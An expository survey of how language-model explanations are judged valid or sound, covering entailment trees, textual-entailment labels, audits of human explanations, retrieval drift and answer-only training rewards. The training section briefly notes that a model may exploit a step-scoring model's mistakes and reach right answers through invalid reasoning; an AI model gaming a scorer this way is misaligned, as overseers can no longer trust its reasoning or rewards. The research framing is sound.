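# Valid steps in language-model explanations: free-form fact chains and operations modelled on proof rules

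## Fact chains, inference steps and the meaning of soundness

A language model is a program that has learned, from large amounts of text, to write text of its own. When people use one to answer questions, the answer often comes with a fact chain: a sequence or tree of statements that the program offers as the reasoning from some starting facts to the answer. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *METGEN*, a system for explaining answers to school science questions, use a chain that in shortened form goes like this:

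- A planet's mass causes that planet's gravity.
- Earth is a planet.
- So Earth's mass causes Earth's gravity.

The statement after "so" is the conclusion, and the two above it are its premises. Together, the three statements make one step, or inference.

Most chains have several steps, because the conclusion of one step can serve as a premise of another. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) gives an example about an invented person called Charlie. Charlie is blue, and anyone blue is kind, so Charlie is kind. Kind people are young, so Charlie is young. Charlie is also big, and anyone both big and young is quiet, so Charlie is quiet. The chain has three steps and five starting statements. A drawing of it has branches, because the last step combines a derived fact, that Charlie is young, with a new starting fact, that Charlie is big.

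A drawing of this kind is called an entailment tree, a term from *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021). The starting facts are the leaves, the answer is the root, and each statement in between should follow from the statements directly beneath it. The paper's dataset, EntailmentBank, contains 1,840 trees that trained annotators wrote for grade-school science questions. The average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps, and the longest have 17 steps. One can also write a tree as a list, as long as each conclusion comes after its premises.

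A program usually gets a chain in one of two ways. One is retrieval, in which the program searches a stock of existing sentences and picks those that look most relevant to the question and answer. *Ranking Facts for Explaining Answers to Elementary Science Questions* (2021) includes such a ranked list for a question whose answer is "gravity". The top two facts are that a ball is a kind of object and that gravity makes objects fall, and both belong to the reference explanation. The remaining fact in that explanation, that coming down is similar to falling, ranks twelfth, behind sentences about rubber, floors and containers. Hong and colleagues point out that retrieved sentences of this kind show what information a system used, but not how the facts combine into new conclusions.

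The alternative is to let the language model write the chain itself. In chain-of-thought prompting, a user shows the model a few questions with the reasoning written out, and the model then writes its own reasoning before it answers. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) studied such chains about made-up families of concepts. A valid chain begins "Fae is a cat. Cats are carnivores. Fae is a carnivore." An invalid example from the paper's list of step types starts the same way and then adds that every carnivore is a cat, which does not follow from anything before it. The models tested, GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, were quite good at single steps, but a model that writes freely can still write an invalid one.

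### Valid steps, sound chains and sound rules

A step is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Validity doesn't depend on whether the premises are actually true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: every toaster is made of gold, and anything made of gold can travel through time, so every toaster can travel through time. This step is valid even though all three statements are false. The article also gives an example of an invalid step: all popes reside at the Vatican, and John Paul II resides at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. All three statements were true when John Paul II was alive, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since a person can live at the Vatican without being pope.

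A chain is sound if its starting facts are true and all its steps are valid. The planet chain is sound. Every step in the toaster chain is also valid, but the chain is unsound because it starts from falsehoods. The same is true of Charlie's chain if we treat it as reasoning about the real world, where blue people are not reliably kind.

Proof rules can also be sound, in a different sense. A proof rule is a formal pattern that licenses a conclusion from premises of a stated form, whatever the subject matter. The rule is sound if every step that fits the pattern is valid. One sound rule is "all A are B; no B are C; so no A are C". When the premises are true, this rule gives a sound argument. If A, B and C are spider monkeys, elephants and animals, the premises are false but the step is still valid. The pope example follows the pattern "all A are F; x is F; so x is an A". This rule is unsound,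 because it would also license the conclusion that the Earth is a basketball, given that basketballs and the Earth are round. A single invalid step shows that a rule is unsound, but no number of valid steps shows that it is sound, which takes an argument about the pattern itself.

### Why sound rules preserve truth

The planet chain looks like a single step, but a logician would normally split it, using two of the most basic rules. Modus ponens takes "if P then Q" together with P, and gives Q. Universal instantiation, which some textbooks call universal elimination, takes a statement about everything and gives the same statement about one named thing. Written out, the chain becomes:

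1. For every x, if x is a planet, then x's mass causes x's gravity. (starting fact)
2. Earth is a planet. (starting fact)
3. If Earth is a planet, then Earth's mass causes Earth's gravity. (universal instantiation, from 1)
4. Earth's mass causes Earth's gravity. (modus ponens, from 2 and 3)

In symbols, ∀x(P(x) → G(x)) gives P(e) → G(e), which together with P(e) gives G(e). Both rules are sound. The first is sound because what holds of everything holds of Earth. The second is sound because "if P then Q" is false when P is true and Q is false, so if the conditional and P are both true, Q must be true.

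How finely to divide a chain into steps is partly a matter of choice. Saparov and He treat universal instantiation and modus ponens as a single rule, which they call modus ponens, while Hong and colleagues call the same pattern "substitution". The chain about Charlie has three steps as Tafjord and colleagues write it, but seven with the basic rules: three uses of universal instantiation, three of modus ponens, and one of the rule that joins "Charlie is big" and "Charlie is young" with "and".

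Sound rules are useful because their guarantee extends from single steps to whole proofs. If a proof uses only sound rules and its starting facts are true, every line in it is true. Logicians prove this by induction on the length of the proof, showing that it holds for the shortest proofs and still holds after each added line.

- Take a proof with one line. That line can only be a starting fact (or a triviality such as "Earth is Earth", which some systems let one write down at any time). So it is true if the starting facts are.
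- Now suppose the claim holds for every proof with fewer than n lines, and take a proof with n lines. By supposition, all the lines before the last are true if the starting facts are. The last line is either a starting fact itself or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. Those earlier lines are true, and a sound rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so the last line is true as well.

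The claim therefore holds for proofs of two lines, then three, and so on without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) carries out the proof for a full set of rules, and Harvey Mudd College's *Metatheory*, a page of course notes, gives the idea in a few plain sentences. Some rules in a full set let a reasoner assume something temporarily, so the claim has to be that each line is true whenever the assumptions it depends on are true.

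Some rules are sound only under certain conditions. Given that something has property P, a mathematician may call it n and reason about n, provided that n is a new name and does not appear in the final conclusion. Without these conditions, one could infer "Earth has rings" from "some planet has rings".

The induction works for a chain of any length, but only if every step is valid. If one step is invalid, the induction no longer guarantees anything that depends on that step's conclusion. The final answer may still be true, as in the pope example, but the chain does not prove it.

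Completeness is the converse of soundness. A system of rules is complete if it can prove every conclusion that follows from given premises. A system can easily have one property without the other. A system with no rules is sound because it proves nothing, and a system that allows any conclusion from any premises is complete. A lecture from Harvey Mudd College similarly describes the two ways of failing as adding rules too zealously and carelessly leaving out rules that proofs need. The combined rule in Saparov and He is an example of having too few rules. It is sound but yields only conclusions about a named individual such as Fae, so it cannot derive "cats are mammals" from "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are mammals", even though that conclusion follows. Standard first-order logic, the logic of "if", "and", "not", "all" and "some", has rule systems that are both sound and complete.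 Kurt Gödel proved the completeness part in 1930.

### The 2021 proposal and the argument behind it

Formal proofs come with a guarantee of soundness that neither retrieval nor free generation provides. Bostrom, Zhao and colleagues (2021) made this contrast the starting point of a research programme in *Flexible Generation of Natural Language Deductions*. They observed that many recent systems supported their answers with chains of intermediate facts, but either retrieved those chains heuristically or let a language model generate them freely, so the chains were "not necessarily sound". They envisioned factoring deduction into "a set of common operations, analogous to proof rules". Each operation applies one kind of inference to ordinary sentences, as a proof rule does to formulas, and they trained models to carry out two of them. They also expected that such a system could generalise to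 any problem that breaks down into the operations it has.

They use "sound" more loosely than logicians do. Their criticism of existing chains is more about whether the facts follow from one another than about whether the starting facts are true, and elsewhere in the same paper they call inferences sound where a logician would call them valid. A follow-up, *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions* (Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues, 2022), also mixes the two terms, reporting a single set of human ratings both as the share of steps that are "sound" and as "step validity".

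Neither paper sets out the case for operations as a formal argument, but it comes to something like this:

1. A chain of valid steps from true facts has a true conclusion.
2. Each operation yields only valid steps.
3. The available operations can express the reasoning that people want done.
4. So people can trust such reasoning, and inspect it.

Line 1 is a matter of logic, and the induction above settles it. The induction applies to trees as well as lists. If the statements beneath each node entail it, the leaves together entail the root. The condition about true facts still matters because operations take their starting facts from somewhere else. Even a perfect operation can pass on an error if it starts from a false sentence in a textbook.

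Line 2 is an empirical claim. A logician can prove that modus ponens is sound because the rule applies to formulas of a fixed shape. An operation on English sentences is usually a trained model, so finding out whether its steps are valid means checking a sample of them. The word "only" also makes the claim strict. If an operation is right nine times in ten and its errors are independent, about 73 percent of three-step chains and 59 percent of five-step chains will contain no invalid steps. The people who judge the sample may also apply a weaker standard than validity. EntailmentBank's annotators, for example, used the standard of what "a person would typically infer".

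Line 3 is about coverage, the share of the wanted reasoning that a given set of operations can express. Coverage resembles completeness, but completeness concerns only the arguments that are valid in some formal language, and a theorem establishes it for first-order logic. The reasoning people want from a question-answering system has no such boundary, and some of it, such as guessing the most likely cause of an event, is not deduction.

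Line 4 draws two conclusions, one about trust and one about inspection. The first depends on everything above it, including the truth of the starting facts. The second depends on less, because a reader can check a chain of small, explicit steps even when some of them are wrong. Whether the chain is faithful, meaning that it reports how the model actually reached its answer, is a separate question.

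Lines 2 and 3 are also in tension. The obvious way to express more reasoning is to add operations or let existing ones accept a wider range of sentences, but either change makes it harder to ensure that every step is valid.

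## The difference between a plausible step and a valid one

The case for operations depends on every step being valid, but much of the data used to train and test such systems comes from people who applied a looser standard. Dalvi and colleagues took EntailmentBank's standard, what "a person would typically infer", from research on textual entailment, now usually called natural language inference. Researchers in that field build programs that determine whether one piece of text follows from another, in a weaker sense of "follows" than the one used in logic.

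### Two standards of entailment

In logic, a step is valid if its premises entail its conclusion. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the usual definition for textual entailment in its competition guidelines, *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011). Under this definition, a text T entails a hypothesis H if a reader of T with ordinary background knowledge would typically infer that H is "most likely true".

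In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues discuss several pairs that meet this definition but are not valid as they stand. A reader infers that there are Algerians in France from "There are Algerians in Paris", using the unstated fact that Paris is in France. A reader infers that Yemen's national language is Arabic from a description of Yemen as a sovereign Arab state, though such a state could have no national language. "Most of the passengers survived" would still be true if all of them had, but a reader infers that some died because a writer who knew that everyone had survived would normally have said so.

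Some steps are valid because of their form and others because of what their words mean. In an example from *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), "Tom is tall" follows from "Tom is tall and thin" whatever "tall" and "thin" mean. "Tom is not overweight" follows from "Tom is thin" only because of what "thin" and "overweight" mean. Proof rules deal only with form, so a formal proof of the second step needs the extra premise that nobody thin is overweight.

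Researchers chose the loose definition on purpose. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe an early dispute in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. In 2005, Annie Zaenen and colleagues wanted a more precise definition that would separate entailment from other kinds of inference. Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that the task should feel natural to untrained people and capture the inferences they make in practice, and most later datasets followed Manning. The loose definition is sensible for a search engine. Korman and colleagues point out that someone who asks whether every whole number has a unique prime factorisation does not want a page that only lists the axioms of set theory, even though the axioms entail the answer.

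### Why labels of plausibility cannot certify validity

A single one of these labels covers both valid and merely plausible inferences, so treating it as evidence of validity causes problems. Stanford NLP Group's *Explanation of Sentence Classification* divided sentence pairs labelled TRUE into two groups. A pair counted as "Entailed" if there was no reasonable world in which the text was true and the hypothesis false, and otherwise as "Implied". For example, a pair was only "Implied" if the text quoted someone's claim and the hypothesis stated that claim as fact. A program that learns from the original TRUE labels gets the same reward for both kinds of pair.

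Steps that are each "most likely" correct can also lead to a false conclusion when they form a chain. Korman and colleagues consider the step from "John entered a million-ticket raffle" to "John lost", a conclusion that is very probably true. Suppose a chain takes this step for each of a million ticket holders with one ticket apiece, then joins the million conclusions with "and". The joining is valid and every earlier step is almost certain, but the final statement is that nobody won, which is false if the raffle has a winner. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox.

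Korman and colleagues avoid the raffle problem by dropping "most likely" and asking what a typical reader would be justified in inferring. But they show that textual entailment, even on this definition, lacks two properties that validity has:

- A valid step stays valid when someone adds premises, but a textual entailment may not survive an addition. "Bill is so responsible" supports the conclusion that Bill is responsible, until an earlier sentence reveals that Bill was late for a meeting after once again forgetting to set an alarm. An annotator who approves a step by looking only at its own premises may therefore reject it after seeing the rest of the tree.
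- If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. Textual entailment doesn't carry over in this way. A long proof can consist of steps that any reader would accept and end in a theorem that no ordinary reader could infer from the axioms.

Another difficulty is that people disagree about what a person would infer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked 50 people to rate each of about 500 sentence pairs on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. If the differences were random error, the ratings for each pair should cluster around one value. For many pairs they did, but for others a model with two or more clusters better predicted held-out ratings. Collecting more ratings or showing people more context did not remove the disagreements.

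For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues had five annotators judge 225 sentence pairs that an earlier dataset had labelled neutral, meaning the first sentence neither entails nor contradicts the second. All five agreed on only 105 pairs. When they split three to two, their average confidence was still 4.67 on a six-point scale, against 5.39 when they were unanimous. A majority vote would therefore hide that the minority was fairly sure too. The study used only neutral pairs from image captions, so other data may show more agreement.

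Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this way of settling labels "entailment by democracy". They think it is reasonable for studying how people use language, but it provides no standard for judging an inference wrong. People make systematic errors in reasoning, and a model could score well by making the same errors.

Better instructions help annotators judge steps, up to a point. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, wrote a rubric with more than 30 conditions for judging whether two or three premises suffice for a conclusion. Their annotators agreed on 79 percent of items, compared with 70 and 61 percent in two earlier datasets whose annotators were told to judge little more than whether the reasoning went wrong. Of about 1,000 steps written by ChatGPT and GPT-4, only 27 percent passed. But steps with "minor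 missing information that does not affect lay reasoning" also passed, so the rubric is a stricter test of plausibility, not a test of validity.

### An audit of human explanations

To test how often human-written explanations are valid, Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, sampled 100 explanations from each of three datasets that researchers use as models of good explanation. In e-SNLI, crowd workers explain, usually in one sentence, why one description of a scene follows from another. In QASC, crowd workers support the answer to a science question with two facts from a collection. WorldTree, which supplied most of the facts for EntailmentBank, explains answers to school science questions in six sentences on average and did not rely on crowd workers.

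Two annotators, both researchers in the field, carried out the audit in three stages. They first rewrote each example as a set of premises and a conclusion. For a multiple-choice question, the explanation supplied the premises, and the conclusion was the question with the correct answer filled in. They then translated the premises and conclusion into first-order logic. Finally, they decided whether the premises entailed the conclusion and chose one of five verdicts. On the 20 examples they shared, they chose the same verdict about 72 percent of the time (70 percent for WorldTree and QASC, 75 percent for e-SNLI).

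| Verdict (percent of explanations) | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, all premises needed | 31.37 | 17.65 | 12.24 | 20.42 |
| Valid, some premises redundant | 31.37 | 7.84 | 26.53 | 21.91 |
| Missing a plausible premise | 17.65 | 21.57 | 38.78 | 26.00 |
| Logical error | 9.80 | 17.65 | 6.12 | 11.19 |
| No discernible argument | 9.80 | 35.29 | 16.33 | 20.47 |
| All valid | 62.74 | 25.49 | 38.77 | 42.33 |
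| All invalid | 37.25 | 74.51 | 61.23 | 57.66 |

"Logical error" covers mistakes such as confusing "some" with "all" or reversing an "if-then" statement. "No discernible argument" means the annotator could find neither a simple mistake nor an obvious premise that would make the explanation valid. The paper's prose gives QASC's invalid rate as 62.74 percent, but that is e-SNLI's valid rate. QASC's three invalid classes in the table add up to 74.51 percent.

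The table may cover only about half of each 100-example sample. Percentages of 100 examples would be whole numbers, but these match counts out of 49 for WorldTree and 51 for each of the other two datasets. With samples that small, each dataset's valid rate would have a margin of error of 12 to 14 percentage points. e-SNLI's lead over the other two would probably still be real, but WorldTree's lead over QASC could be chance. Pooling the three datasets gives 87 invalid explanations out of 151, which makes it likely, but not certain, that most explanations are invalid.

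The audit also assessed whole explanations rather than single steps, so its results don't show what share of EntailmentBank's steps are valid. The section on logic solvers describes a 2026 audit of human derivations.

### The bean-plant example

Valentino and colleagues work through one WorldTree example in detail. Some students are studying bean plants, and the question asks which trait is not affected by changes in the environment. The correct answer is seed type, and the explanation amounts to this:

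1. A plant's seed type is an inherited characteristic.
2. Inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones.
3. An organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics.
4. A plant is a kind of organism.
5. A bean plant is a kind of plant.
6. "Trait" means the same as "characteristic".

Most readers would accept this. Statements 1 and 2 imply that seed type is not acquired, but statement 3 does not rule out that the environment also affects characteristics that are not acquired. If A(w) means that w is an acquired characteristic and E(w) means that the environment affects w, statement 3 is A(w) → E(w). When A(w) is false, E(w) can still be true or false. The argument needs E(w) → A(w), which means that the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics. Valentino and colleagues allow this rereading, since general statements in English are often vague about the direction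 of implication.

The argument now shows that the environment does not affect seed type, but the question was about *changes* in the environment. The argument is still missing the premise that if a change in the environment affects a trait, then the environment affects that trait.

With that premise, the argument is valid. Suppose a change in the environment did affect a bean plant's seed type. Then the new premise implies that the environment affects its seed type, and statement 3, as reread, implies that seed type is acquired. But statements 1 and 2 rule that out, so no change in the environment affects seed type.

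A reader could easily supply the wrong premise here. In defining its verdicts, the paper gives "If x affects y, then a change to x affects y" as an example of a reasonable missing premise. This sounds much like the premise above, but it runs in the opposite direction and would not close the gap.

The verdict was "missing plausible premise". An annotator less willing to reinterpret statement 3 might have called it a logical error, since reversing an implication counts as one.

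### Four kinds of defective explanation

An explanation can lack a premise, as in the bean-plant case, and adding the premise then repairs it. Other defects need different treatment.

Sometimes the conclusion is true but the premises do not support it. Bostrom and colleagues rate such generated conclusions as "Unsupported". In an example from Weir and colleagues, the conclusion is that erosion best explains the width of the Grand Canyon. The premises are that the canyon's landscape has changed by becoming wider, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the Grand Canyon is a landscape. All of these statements are true, but the premises support deposition, one of the wrong answers to the same question, just as well, because deposition can also change a landscape.

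Reversing an implication means using "all A are B" as if it were "all B are A". In one QASC question, about what group chordates belong to, the answer key has "vertebrates". The explanation is that chordates have a closed circulatory system and that vertebrates have one too. Reaching the answer requires the reverse of the second fact, that everything with a closed circulatory system is a vertebrate, but earthworms have one and are not vertebrates. The answer is also false, since vertebrates are a subgroup of chordates. The correct answer, "animals", was among the options marked wrong.

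Reversing a premise is valid when the premise is a definition, because a definition holds in both directions. One of EntailmentBank's sample steps infers that sodium chloride is a compound because compounds consist of two or more chemically combined elements and so does sodium chloride. As worded, this step has the same fault as the chordate argument, but its first premise is meant as a definition.

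An explanation may just repeat a premise. In one e-SNLI example, the premise is that four people are bandaging a head wound, the conclusion is that people are bandaging an injured head, and the explanation is that people are bandaging an injured head wound. This is valid, because any statement entails itself, but it explains nothing. Half of e-SNLI's valid explanations had redundant premises, and many of those repeated the conclusion.

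Models trained on textual-entailment data can learn to repeat their premises. Bostrom and colleagues trained a model on about 103,000 pairs from MNLI, a large dataset of this kind, and asked it to draw conclusions from 100 pairs of QASC facts. Only 8 percent of its conclusions were both valid and new, and it tended to repeat the premises. The two sentences in a pair labelled "entailment" often share many words, so copying is easy to learn.

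### Are unstated premises harmless?

People often leave premises out of an argument, usually without objection, and such an argument is called an enthymeme. One could object that the audit is too harsh on enthymemes, since a quarter of the explanations needed only a reasonable extra premise. Counting these as valid would raise the average from 42 to 68 percent. Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe, without fully endorsing, the stronger view of some philosophers that all everyday reasoning is deduction with some premises left out. They point out that the reasoning in a maths problem about the area of a field is still deductive, even though the problem doesn't define a rectangle or state the formula for its area.

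Many gaps are harmless. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) follows guidelines under which annotators mark an unstated part only if it is controversial. One of its examples is a tweet whose author argues against a vaccine by saying that they want to have babies. The unstated premise, that the vaccine causes infertility, is the point in dispute. Someone who finds the argument plausible may have accepted that premise without noticing.

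The same error occurs with less political subjects. In an example from Weir and colleagues, a language model generated an argument that the actor Frank Vincent appeared in several mob films by the director Ralph De Vito. Its premises were that Vincent appeared in several mob films and that De Vito directed several mob films, but they don't establish that these were the same films. The question's other options included Martin Scorsese, who directed Vincent in *Goodfellas* and *Casino*.

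A checker needs to know what the missing premise is, not just that one exists, because any argument becomes valid if you add the premise "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion." For this reason, *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) treats entailment as only a "mechanical completeness check" and uses known patterns of argument to limit what annotators may add. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026) has a language model propose the missing premise after telling the model whether the claim follows from the stated premise or contradicts it. The proposed premise is one way to complete the argument, but a person still has to judge whether it is true.

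People can spot errors in a premise once it is written down. In *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 translate explanations from the same three datasets into logic and rewrite those that a theorem prover could not verify. The share verified rose from 36 to 84 percent for e-SNLI, from 12 to 55 percent for QASC and from 2 to 37 percent for WorldTree. The low starting figures partly reflect errors in the translations. Human reviewers found the rewritten explanations almost entirely factual, but a few for QASC contained false generalisations, such as the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false because snakes are also tetrapods.

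The bean-plant argument has a similar weakness. If the environment affects only acquired characteristics, and no inherited characteristic is acquired, then the environment affects no inherited characteristic. But plant height, one of the wrong answers, is partly inherited and depends on water and light. Unless "inherited" means "entirely inherited", the completed argument is valid but not sound.

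## Why retrieval and free generation give no guarantee

The audit of human explanations showed that even people who set out to explain an answer often write invalid steps. Programs that retrieve or generate chains have a further problem, because neither method is designed to produce valid steps. Retrieval favours sentences that are relevant, and generation favours text that is likely.

### Retrieval and semantic drift

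The simplest sign of relevance is shared words. Jhamtani and Clark (2020), in *Learning to Explain*, used it to build two-fact chains for the science questions in QASC:

1. They searched 17 million sentences for the 20 that best matched the words of the question and its correct answer.
2. For each of these, they found four more sentences. Each had to contain a word from the question or answer that the first sentence lacked, and a word from the first sentence that the question and answer lacked.
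3. They dropped pairs that did not mention part of the question and part of the answer.
4. They kept the ten pairs with the highest combined search scores.

The second stage adds a sentence that connects the first one to the rest of the question, so the pair looks like a chain. For example, one question asks what eats krill and plankton, and the answer is sponges. A good pair is "Filter feeders eat krill and plankton" and "Sponges are filter feeders". A bad pair is "Whales eat krill and plankton, which are tiny animals" and "Sponges contain microscopic animals". The bad pair also has a linking word, "animals", but the two sentences imply nothing about what sponges eat.

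Three crowd workers judged each of the 98,780 resulting chains, and a majority found about 26 percent of the chains reasonable. The top-ranked chain was reasonable for 47 percent of the test questions. For 24 percent of the questions, none of the ten chains was reasonable, even though each QASC question was built around a valid pair of facts.

These are judgements of plausibility, not validity. They may be too generous, because an argument can look fine even when its pattern is invalid. Jhamtani and Clark discuss the pattern "X contains Y; Z are in X; so Z are in Y". It looks fine when the premises are that cells contain nuclei and proteins are in cells, and the conclusion is that proteins are in nuclei. But the same pattern leads from "smog contains ozone" and "particulates are in smog" to the conclusion that particulates are in ozone. The judgements are also too strict in one respect, because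 a chain failed if one of its two facts justified the answer alone.

A program can also learn relevance from examples. Jhamtani and Clark trained a classifier on the workers' judgements and used it to rank the chains, which raised the share of questions with a reasonable chain at the top from 47 to 55 percent. No ranking could have exceeded 76 percent, because the other questions had no reasonable chain.

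Longer chains are more likely to wander off the subject, a problem known as semantic drift. *Multi-hop Inference for Sentence-level TextGraphs* (Jansen, 2018) gives the example of a program that, while reasoning about how plants grow, adds a sentence about seed funding for a company. Another example starts from the question of what a peach tree's flowers are for. The answer is that they attract bees, and the word "bee" leads to a sentence about how long worker bees live. Each link looks acceptable by itself, but nothing keeps the whole chain on the subject.

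Jansen collected 9,784 ratings of sentences for 14 elementary science questions to measure how often shared words connect useful facts. The measurement covered pairs in which one sentence shared a word with the question, the other shared a word with the answer, and the two shared a word with each other. Both sentences were highly useful in 13.4 percent of these pairs from a collection written for explanations, 3.0 percent from study guides and 0.04 percent from Simple Wikipedia. A bigger collection contains more of the facts a chain needs, but also far more accidental links. Explanations for these questions need four to six facts on average, and Jansen estimates the chance of assembling four useful ones from the study guides at about 1 in 187,000.

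Those figures describe picking linked sentences at random, so a real retrieval system should do much better, though drift still affects such systems. *Hybrid Autoregressive Inference for Scalable Multi-hop Explanation Regeneration* (2021) tested a system that combined several signals of relevance. The combined system held up better than its separate parts on explanations with six or more facts, but the paper still describes drift as more likely in longer explanations.

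### What a generator learns to produce

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. People write many valid arguments, so likely text is often valid, but not always. Bostrom and colleagues gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, some premises followed by the word "Therefore". Only about 1 percent of its continuations were valid conclusions that did more than repeat a premise. Current models are far better at this, but predicting likely text still doesn't require each statement to follow from the ones before it.

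A generator that is given the answer in advance can also go wrong by writing whatever statement is needed to reach it. For example, if it has to support "sponges eat krill and plankton" and has only the sentence about whales, it could add "sponges eat whatever whales eat". The step would then be valid, but the chain would rest on a falsehood. Systems that write a whole entailment tree at once, which the section on search discusses, can do the same when they are given the answer.

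*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing the correct answer improves a model's reasoning. Four lightweight models wrote reasoning for 125 problems from each of four datasets, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. Automatic measures of quality showed no consistent change on two datasets and a small drop on grade-school maths for all four models. Scores rose on the fourth dataset, but there the measures compared the reasoning with text that contained the correct answer, so copying the answer was enough to raise them. Most differences were only one or two hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1. The test gives little reason to think that the answer did much harm, but it didn't reliably help.

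### Training on final answers alone

Developers often train reasoning models further by having them attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that end in the right answer. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) calls this a standard method. In its simplest form, the reward is

R(x, y) = 1 if the final answer in attempt y to problem x is correct, and 0 otherwise.

The reward formula does not include the steps, so a valid chain and a broken one earn the same reward if they end in the same answer. *AudioRSI* (2026) gives an example in which a model that reasons about sounds described a moving car's engine as idling but still answered correctly. A reward based only on the answer would not penalize this error.

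This kind of reward is still useful because, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, it is reliable and hard to exploit as long as the program that checks answers is trustworthy. Scores for individual steps usually come from another trained model, which may be biased, and the model being trained may learn to exploit the scoring model's mistakes.

A chain that contains errors can still reach the right answer. Two errors can cancel, as when a model doubles a number and later halves it, with no justification for either step. The model can also make a false claim but never use it, because it abandons that line of thought and starts again.

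Sometimes a model reaches the right answer by luck, through reasoning that doesn't support it. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, describe a question about how a mute on a violin's bridge changes the instrument, including whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down. The model argued that an amplitude, which is a different quantity, goes down, and answered "down". The answer was right because the mute's added mass also lowers the frequency. In another question, the model had to count how many of a set of numbers lie below 14. It wrongly claimed that two of them were equal. They were about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was correct.

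*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) puts the problem in terms of probability. Suppose the reasoning after each step is in either a good state (G) or a bad one (B), and a right answer means that it ends in a good one. For a chain of two steps that starts in a good state,

P(right answer) = P(G → G → G) + P(G → B → G).

A model can reach the right answer through a chain with no errors or through one that went wrong and recovered, so a reader can't tell from the answer alone which happened.

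Rewarding only the final answer still indirectly favours valid chains, because a valid chain from true facts always reaches a true conclusion and a broken one only sometimes does. This effect is weaker the more easily a broken chain can reach the right answer. In one 2026 experiment (described in the section on logic solvers), answer-only training produced 91 percent accuracy but only 22 percent valid reasoning.

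### How errors add up over a chain

If each step is valid with probability p, and the steps are independent, then all n steps in a chain are valid with probability pⁿ:

| Chance that a step is valid | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Without independence, one can still give a lower bound. Let ε₁, ε₂, ..., εₙ be the error rates of the steps. The chance that at least one step is invalid is at most the sum of these rates, since adding them up counts a chain with several invalid steps more than once. So

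P(all steps valid) ≥ 1 − (ε₁ + ε₂ + ... + εₙ).

For 20 steps with an error rate of 1 percent each, the bound is 0.80, close to the 0.82 in the table. At 5 percent each, the bound is zero and therefore uninformative. The true share of chains with no invalid step could be as high as 0.95 if all the errors fell in the same 5 percent of chains. The bound guarantees that at least 95 percent of 20-step chains have no invalid step only if the average error rate per step is 0.25 percent or less.

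In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same chains. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a panel of language models look for defects in 1,920 solutions to problems from AIME 2026, an American school mathematics competition. The open-weight model Nemotron 3 Super wrote the solutions, which averaged about 154 steps. The panel flagged about 3 percent of the steps. If errors were independent, a solution of average length would have about a 1 percent chance of containing none, but 54 percent of the solutions had no flagged defect of any consequence. Models make more errors on hard problems than on easy ones, and one false premise can invalidate every later step that depends on it.

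The formula is also a misleading estimate of how often the *answer* will be right, because using it that way assumes that every step matters and that models never correct themselves. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped which steps drew on which in reasoning about maths and science problems. Of the wrong steps made by three open-weight reasoning models, 79.6 percent did not feed into the final answer, 6.0 percent fed into a right answer, and 14.4 percent led to a wrong one. The models also checked a recent step about 19 times per solution. If only 8 of a chain's 20 steps support the answer, and each step is valid with probability 0.95, the chance that all 8 are valid is 0.66, compared with 0.36 for all 20.

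Error rates per step also depend on how the text is divided into steps. Wang and colleagues split the text at paragraph breaks that follow the end of a sentence, and they warn that a finer or coarser division would change their rates. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers divide the text in the same way.

Long chains still give models more chances to fail. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026) found that frontier models did better on its problems when given correct intermediate answers than when given only the intermediate questions. The models could often follow a sensible plan, but they had trouble deriving correct intermediate values and retaining them.

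The share of right answers that come from flawed chains depends on how often flawed chains reach the right answer. Suppose 36 percent of chains are fully valid and start from true facts, and the rest reach the right answer half the time. Then 47 percent of the right answers come from flawed chains. If flawed chains reach the right answer only one time in ten, the share falls to 15 percent.

### Invalid steps behind correct answers

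Two papers from 2026 start from such cases. Ling and colleagues distinguish steps that are wrong in themselves from chains whose steps each look fine but that leave something out or contain needless detours. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) study questions that require facts from several documents, and use the term "spurious correctness" for right answers that models reach through invalid reasoning. They also checked three popular benchmarks of such questions. Their program could not find a path of supported facts from the supplied passages to the official answer for about 3 to 14 percent of the questions, depending on the benchmark. A model that gets one of these questions right may be relying on memory or a guess, but the program uses a language model to extract the facts and may also have missed a path.

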